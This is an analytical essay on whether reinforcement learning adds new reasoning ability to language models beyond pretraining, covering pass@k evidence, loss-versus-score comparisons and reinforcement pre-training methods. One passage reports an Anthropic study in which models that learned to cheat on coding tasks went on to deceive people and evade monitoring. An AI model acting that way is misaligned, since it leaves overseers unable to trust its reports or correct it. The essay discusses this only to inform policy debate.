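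*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains how a model can lose solutions during reinforcement learning. It sorts problems by how well the base model handles them, from easy to out of reach. Its mathematical model predicts that the losses fall on borderline problems, where the base model usually takes a wrong approach and occasionally a right one. Training can settle on the wrong approach before it ever samples the right one. If the right approach appears in 0.5% of attempts, about one in 25 groups of eight attempts contains it. With ten groups per problem, training has a two-thirds chance of never rewarding it. The paper proposes a remedy to preserve such solutions, but doesn't suggest that the remedy finds approaches the base model lacks.

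*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* analyzes the trade-off mathematically and limits how many times the two pass@k curves can cross. A model that improves on every problem gains in both pass@1 and pass@k, so the subtitle's claim that every gain in pass@1 lowers pass@k can hold only under certain conditions.

A study of models' internal representations gives some support to the view that RLVR adds little. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined how models represent errors in arithmetic reasoning. It found that RLVR improved the models' answers by changing output probabilities, without reshaping those representations. But a model could learn new ways to combine steps without changing how it represents arithmetic errors.

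### Better steps open longer chains

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes a position between the two sides. The chance of getting every step of a solution right falls exponentially with the number of steps. RLVR can therefore make a previously unsolvable problem solvable just by making each familiar step more reliable.

Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a base model gets each one right 60% of the time. Its chance of completing the proof is about 1 in 27,000, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is still less than 1%. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model completes the proof in 36% of attempts. It can then reach conclusions that the base model almost never could, without having learned any new kind of step.

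Both sides of the dispute can be right about such a case, because prediction taught the model every step and reinforcement learning made the whole proof possible. If nobody had ever combined those steps, the conclusion may be one that nobody who wrote the training text could have reached.

The evidence from small models with short training supports Yue and colleagues' main claim, that RLVR mostly raises the probability of solutions the base model can already find. It doesn't support a strict ceiling at the base model's ability, and it doesn't settle what happens with the far longer training that large developers can run.

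### The same loss, 22 points apart

A comparison of OpenAI's models gives a rough measure of how much developers can add after pretraining. oaoage reports the figures from Anthropic's reply to OpenAI. The scores come from AECI, Anthropic's general capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss, nats per token | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
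| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index Anthropic chose. It also scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, whose base model predicts text better. The choice of index doesn't seem to matter much for the reasoning models, since Epoch AI puts o1 at 143 and o3 at 147 on its own index.

Reinforcement learning may not account for all of the 22 points. OpenAI states that it trained its o-series models with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering. AI Futures' best guess, in *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, is that OpenAI also fine-tuned them on high-quality data, which means training them to predict selected text. The o-series models also write far more before they answer.

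The timing of progress is consistent with reasoning training having a large effect. Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's losses that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the exception of GPT-4.5, which was a larger model.

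The LessWrong user nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, observes that each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. He asks whether Anthropic's speedup came later simply because it began large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning later. This is a plausible guess, but the timing alone can't rule out other causes, such as AI systems helping with the research.

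The gap between loss and ability also matters for policy. Pachocki proposed shared limits, each of which companies would cross only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. According to oaoage, Kaplan warned that basing such a limit on pretraining loss would shift development toward reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Anthropic also points out, according to Lorica, that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

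*预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) illustrates the danger with an Anthropic study from November 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. A limit on loss would not detect this kind of change.

### Training gains and longer thinking

Toby Ord has tried to separate what reinforcement learning adds directly from what models gain by thinking longer when people use them. For the first reasoning models, he found that training raised scores somewhat even when the reasoning stayed the same length. It also let the models make good use of reasoning about 30 times as long, in his example, and the extra length accounted for most of the gain.

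Ord used OpenAI's charts of o1's scores on AIME problems to compare the effects of more reinforcement learning and more thinking. About 100 times as much computing power for reinforcement learning raised the score from roughly 33% to 66%, while about 100 times as much for thinking raised it from roughly 20% to 80%. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, so Ord inferred both factors of 100 from the spacing of the marks. He estimates that ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the score as much as letting a model think three times as long. The comparison between o1 and o3 fits this rule. He estimates that o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and that o1 would need about three times as many tokens to match it.

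These figures suggest that much of o3's lead over GPT-4o would disappear if both had to answer at the same length. In Ord's account, training still deserves credit because reinforcement learning makes the additional tokens productive. A base model can write for longer too, but it may repeat itself or fail to detect a mistake.

Pass@k also gives a model more computing power, but uses it for separate attempts that can't build on each other. Suppose a problem has ten steps, and a model finds each one with a probability of 10%. Separate attempts would succeed about once in ten billion. A model that can recognize a correct step and continue from it needs about ten tries per step, or 100 in total. A base model that fails at pass@1,024 might therefore have already learned every necessary step but lack the ability to check its work and keep going.

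### An algorithm that no author had found

AI systems have now produced results that nobody had written down. One concerns 3-SAT, a central problem in computer science. It asks whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every setting takes 2^n steps. Better algorithms had reduced the constant that multiplies n in the exponent, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis held that no algorithm could bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

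*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted this hypothesis. The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent, as a fraction of n, approaches zero as the problem gets larger. The algorithm also counts the settings that satisfy the conditions, which is a harder task. An internal Claude research model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and the result has a computer-checked proof. According to the paper, OpenAI has claimed a similar proof, which one of its internal models produced independently at about the same time.

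The model would not have found this algorithm by copying what people believed, because many researchers had built on the assumption that no such algorithm existed. But it could draw on a great deal of human work. The paper's 92 references include work on tensors, counting problems and the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. This fits the idea that a model can learn the parts of a superhuman inference from text by many authors and combine them in a way that none of those authors did.

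In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), von Hippel, a science writer and former theoretical physicist, describes challenging AI companies to solve a problem in his old field. A month later, Claude had computed a nine-loop amplitude, a quantity describing how particles scatter in a simplified theory of particle physics. Physicists already knew in principle how to do this, but von Hippel chose the task because he expected the computation to be hard. The result is better evidence that Claude can carry out a long calculation reliably than that it can come up with a new idea.

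Neither account describes how the developer trained the model. Kaplan writes in general terms that reinforcement learning teaches language models to solve science problems and write code. Anthropic's paper gives no figures for the research model's size, pretraining loss or amount of reinforcement learning. It also doesn't state whether the reinforcement learning included mathematical proofs, or whether the 14 million tokens came from one continuous line of work or many parallel attempts.

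The research model's use of 14 million tokens is not extraordinary, since Yue and colleagues' tests could use nearly 17 million on a single problem (1,024 attempts of up to 16,384 tokens each). A useful experiment would be to give its base model the same 14 million tokens. If the base model succeeded, that would mean pretraining had supplied most of the ability; otherwise, later training had added something essential, possibly only the persistence to complete a long argument.

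### Do the two stages multiply each other?

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes pretraining as supplying a model's knowledge and later training as giving it access to that knowledge. On this view, reinforcement learning can't bring out knowledge the model lacks, but without later training the model may fail to use what it knows.

Several results fit this account. A model learns little from RLVR on problems it almost never solves, as with Llama-3.1-8B, so a stronger base model can train on harder ones. Better prediction also helps more on a long problem if later training has taught the model to check and connect its steps. OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics came after its models' pretraining loss had fallen well below o3's, though its reinforcement learning methods probably improved over the same period.

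This evidence supports the claim that each stage makes the other more valuable. It is harder to tell whether the gains literally multiply. If o3 uses GPT-4o's base model, as SemiAnalysis reports, the AECI scores provide three of the four numbers needed for a simple test.

| | GPT-4o's base model | GPT-4.5's base model |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning training | 127 | 137 |
| With o3's reasoning training | 149 | Not available |

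If the two improvements were additive, the missing score would be 159. A higher score would mean that reasoning training helps a better base model more than a weaker one.

Even the fourth number might not be enough to answer the question, because the answer depends on the scale. If every ten points on the index doubled the length of the tasks a model could complete, gains that add on the index would multiply when measured by task length.

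## Can reasoning before each prediction make hard tokens learnable?

Better pretraining seems to make reinforcement learning more effective. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* trained chess models with up to a billion weights, first on human games and then, with reinforcement learning, on puzzles with checkable answers. A model's pretraining loss predicted its performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning well, and models trained on more games improved faster. These experiments kept the two stages separate, as is usual, but other researchers have merged them. Their models write out some reasoning before predicting the next token of ordinary text, and get a reward if the reasoning helps.

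An ordinary model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Suppose the next token follows from the context in twenty steps, each depending on the last, but the model can do only ten steps per token. Unless there is a shortcut, it can do little better than guess, and the token looks like noise. If the model can write down intermediate results first, each one becomes context for the next, and each of the twenty steps becomes an easy prediction.

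### Fifty bits and one answer

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues demonstrated this with a parity puzzle in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025). Each text listed 50 numbers, all either +1 or −1, and ended with their product. Three quarters of the texts gave the product immediately. The rest first gave the running product after each number, so every step needed only one multiplication.

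After about 10 million examples, a network trained only on prediction was still right just half the time when it always chose its most likely token. The researchers then rewarded it for correct final answers, and its accuracy rose to 100% after a tiny fraction of that number of additional examples.

The network had learned the long method during pretraining, but when sampling at random it used it only a quarter of the time, the same share as in the texts. Long answers were always right, while short ones were right half the time. Training only on correct answers therefore doubles the odds of a long answer each round, from 1:3 to 2:3 and then 4:3, until the network nearly always writes out the steps.

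Tsilivis and colleagues stress that the network was large and deep enough to compute the product directly, but couldn't learn how from a feasible number of examples. Written steps can therefore make a token learnable even when the network could in principle compute it in a single pass. The experiment is less informative about new methods of reasoning, because a quarter of the training texts already included the intermediate steps.

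### A thought after every token

Most text doesn't include its author's working. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, tried to have a model fill it in. After every token of a web page, the model wrote several short "thoughts" and predicted the next few tokens with the help of each. A small extra network decided how much weight to give the prediction made after the thought and how much to give the ordinary one. The reward was

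reward = log q(true next tokens | context, thought) − average over the thoughts tried at that point

where q is the model's probability. The researchers scored several tokens ahead so that the reward would depend less on the exact next word. They also ignored negative rewards, which made training more stable but may have biased it.

They trained the base model Mistral 7B on OpenWebMath, which raised its GSM8K score from 5.9% to 10.9% when it had to answer without visible working. Its score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose from 36.3% to 47.2%. Training on C4, which has less technical text, brought smaller gains, to 8.1% and 42.6%.

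Thinking before each prediction barely improved the average prediction, but it helped disproportionately with difficult tokens. In one sample of mathematical text, the tokens it helped predict included the name of a theorem and the start of the next step in a proof. Zelikman and colleagues suspect that extra thought does little or nothing to improve predictions of most online text, and they note that it gives no advantage to a model that already predicts the true distribution.

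### Rewarding the right token

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, used much longer reasoning and a simpler reward:

reward = 1 if the prediction matches the start of the true continuation and ends at a token boundary, otherwise 0

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* objects that a model can exploit Quiet-STaR's reward by repeating the target token in its thought. The paper trains a model with 14 billion weights, which had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, on OmniMATH, a collection of 4,428 competition problems with solutions. It selects hard tokens by discarding positions where a smaller model's predictions have low entropy. The larger model makes eight attempts to predict each remaining token.

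The table gives the share of tokens predicted correctly in solutions held out of training. The three groups are tokens with entropy above 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

| 14-billion-weight model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, predicting directly | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Before training, reasoning first | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| After training, reasoning first | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

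Before the model was trained to reason, reasoning made its predictions far worse. After training, reasoning beat direct prediction by three to four percentage points in every group, so the gain was proportionally largest on the hard tokens. The trained model performed about as well as a direct predictor with 32 billion weights. However, the comparison doesn't include a direct predictor trained on the same solutions, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with how such solutions are written.

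The model's reasoning suggests that this matters. In one example, the text had reached the words "go over some", and the model considered whether "examples", "steps" or "methods" was more usual in teaching material. Predicting an author's phrasing is part of the task, but it has little to do with mathematics. Selecting tokens by entropy doesn't separate tokens that are hard because of phrasing from those that are hard because of the mathematics, and it also keeps noise tokens.

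The model also improved at answering ordinary questions. Its score rose from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and from 36.1% to 39.0% on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions.

An exact-match reward favours always naming the most likely token, so the trained model guesses the next token better, but its probabilities aren't necessarily closer to the true distribution.

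### Rewarding the gain in probability

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, returned to probabilities. Their reward compares the model's prediction after a thought with a prediction made without one:

reward = log q(next token | context, thought) − log q_slow(next token | context)

Here q_slow comes from a copy of the model that lags behind its updates. If the model gives "43" a probability of 0.25 without thinking and 0.9 after a thought, the reward is 1.28 nats.

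The researchers prove that the average reward equals the reduction in expected loss. Since the entropy of the text is the same with or without the thought, it cancels, leaving

average reward = KL(p‖q_slow) − KL(p‖q after the thought)

The second divergence can't be negative, so the average reward for a thought can't exceed the reducible loss of the direct prediction. For a coin flip to which the model already assigns the correct probabilities, that limit is zero. The reward therefore separates noise from learnable difficulty without any filter, provided that some of the model's thoughts help.

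It also gives partial credit. A thought that raises the probability of the right token from 0.1% to 1% increases the reward by 2.3 nats. Under the exact-match reward, as in RLVR, the model learns nothing from a token if all eight attempts fail.

In the experiments, the model wrote 16 thoughts about one randomly chosen token in each document. Training changed only the probabilities of the thoughts and used no ordinary prediction loss. The table shows average scores on mathematics and science tests before and after the usual later training, which included RLVR.

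| Model | Ordinary training | With RLP | Ordinary, then later training | RLP, then later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.3% | 36.0% | 39.3% | 42.5% |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | 42.8% | 61.3% | 65.3% | 68.1% |

The larger model's lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8 after later training, so most of the initial gain was ability that later training would have brought out anyway. RLP does seem to leave a lasting benefit, but a much smaller one. The initial gain was also uneven. Before later training, the larger model improved by 17 points on Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, but fell by 13 on problems from the AMC competition.

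Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compared their reward with the exact-match reward on Qwen3-1.7B. With the same number of target tokens, RLP averaged 42.9% and the exact-match method averaged 35.7%.

### Sentences, judges and loops

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, had models predict the next sentence instead. A second model gave a reward of 1 if the prediction meant the same as the start of the true continuation. This removes some of the pressure to match an author's wording. Qwen3-4B scored 27.2% on AIME 2024 after this training, compared with 20.6% after a short round of instruction training.

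After RLVR, the model that had practised on sentences solved 53.5% of the AIME 2024 problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 49.8% for one that hadn't. Eight attempts are too few to show that this extended the limits of the model's reasoning, as the researchers say it did, because base models typically overtook RLVR models only after tens or hundreds of attempts. The training text also included selected mathematics questions with answers, so the gains may not all come from ordinary documents.

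*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) moves further away from the original text. In one method, a stronger model judges the original continuation, its own rewrite and the learner's attempts, and rewards whichever is best. The learner can earn a higher reward by writing a better continuation than the original. The quality of the reward depends on the judge, which so far has been an existing model with ordinary training. In another method, a stronger model inserts reasoning into the training text, and the learner then practises producing useful thoughts of its own.

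Two other successors try to avoid the cost of long written thoughts. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) trains a model in stages and ends with reinforcement learning that returns it to ordinary prediction, without any thoughts. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoopRPT*, worked with a network that can pass its internal state through the same layers up to four times before predicting. The reward after k passes is

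reward = log q(next token after k passes) − log q_slow(next token) − penalty × (k − usual number of passes)

They trained only on high-entropy tokens and made the time penalty smaller for harder ones. With all four passes, the accuracy of a model with 2.6 billion weights rose from 74.3% to 76.9% on easy tokens and from 34.5% to 38.1% on hard ones. When it could stop early, it averaged 2.3 passes on hard tokens instead of 3.5 and was still more accurate than before. The reduction in computation is promising, but four passes allow far less extra computation than thousands of written tokens, so the method may not help with long chains of inference.

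### The cost of thinking about one token

Longer thoughts were much more useful in Hatamizadeh and colleagues' tests. After training with a limit of 64 tokens per thought, Qwen3-1.7B's average score was 11.5%, down from 34.0% before training. The score was 38.9% with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 42.2% with 2,048. Doubling the limit again made almost no difference.

Generating such thoughts takes a lot of computing power. One run took 200 steps with 512 documents each and trained on one target token per document, or 102,400 in total. The researchers estimate that it used as much computing power as ordinary training on 6 billion tokens. That is 35 times the computing power needed to read the documents once, but about 59,000 times as much per target token as ordinary training. Dong and colleagues' method can require a similar amount per target token, since eight attempts of up to 8,192 tokens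 come to about 65,000 tokens.

Reasoning before each prediction can still be worth the extra compute. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B with ordinary prediction, using 35 times as much text so that the compute matched RLP's. The model averaged 38.0% with ordinary prediction and 43.4% with RLP.

But reasoning at this length before every token in pretraining would take more compute than any developer has. Suppose a developer uses 10% as much compute on this method as on pretraining with 15 trillion tokens. At 59,000 times the ordinary compute per token, that is enough for about 25 million target tokens. If one token in 10,000 needs superhuman inference and the developer picks targets at random, only about 2,500 of the targets will need it. Choosing the right tokens therefore matters far more with this method than in ordinary pretraining.

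No developer seems to have publicly described training a flagship model this way at large scale. The largest models in these experiments had 14 billion weights. NVIDIA's researchers led the work on RLP, but when the company pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion tokens, it distinguished the two phases of training by the variety and quality of their text (NVIDIA, 2026). *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) describes reinforcement pre-training as an effective warm-up for later reinforcement learning, a more modest role than replacing ordinary pretraining.

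### A lower floor and a larger share for hard tokens

These methods lower the floor for a given network because they enlarge the set of predictions it can make. In the parity puzzle, a network that answers immediately has a loss of 0.69 nats on the product, the same as on a coin flip. A network that writes out the steps can bring that loss close to zero. The entropy of the text stays the same, because a thought adds no information about the next token beyond what was already in the context or the network's weights.

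Training on thoughts can also give hard tokens a larger share of the update. A filter can remove easy tokens, and tokens on which all thoughts do equally well add nothing to the update. Suppose the filter keeps the most uncertain tenth of the text, including every token that needs superhuman inference, and thoughts make a difference on one in 20 of the tokens it keeps. If tokens needing superhuman inference are one in 10,000 of the original text, they make up one in 50 of the tokens that affect training. This assumes the model's thoughts sometimes help with them. If no thought ever helps, as with well-encrypted text, their share is zero.

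In principle, this kind of training could reward a discovery. A model reading notes on the unknown disease might write down a partly correct theory that no doctor had proposed. If the theory made the model assign a higher probability to "fever" for the right patients, the thought would earn a reward, because it is checked against the later text.

None of the experiments has shown a model doing this. The tests use school problems, competition mathematics and exam questions whose answers people already know, and the hard tokens come mostly from solutions that people wrote. When a thought helps a model predict the next line of a proof, the model has probably recovered a step that the author worked out but didn't write down. Better prediction of such tokens is evidence that a model has come closer to the author's reasoning. Even the best model tested with written thoughts got three quarters of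 the hard tokens wrong.
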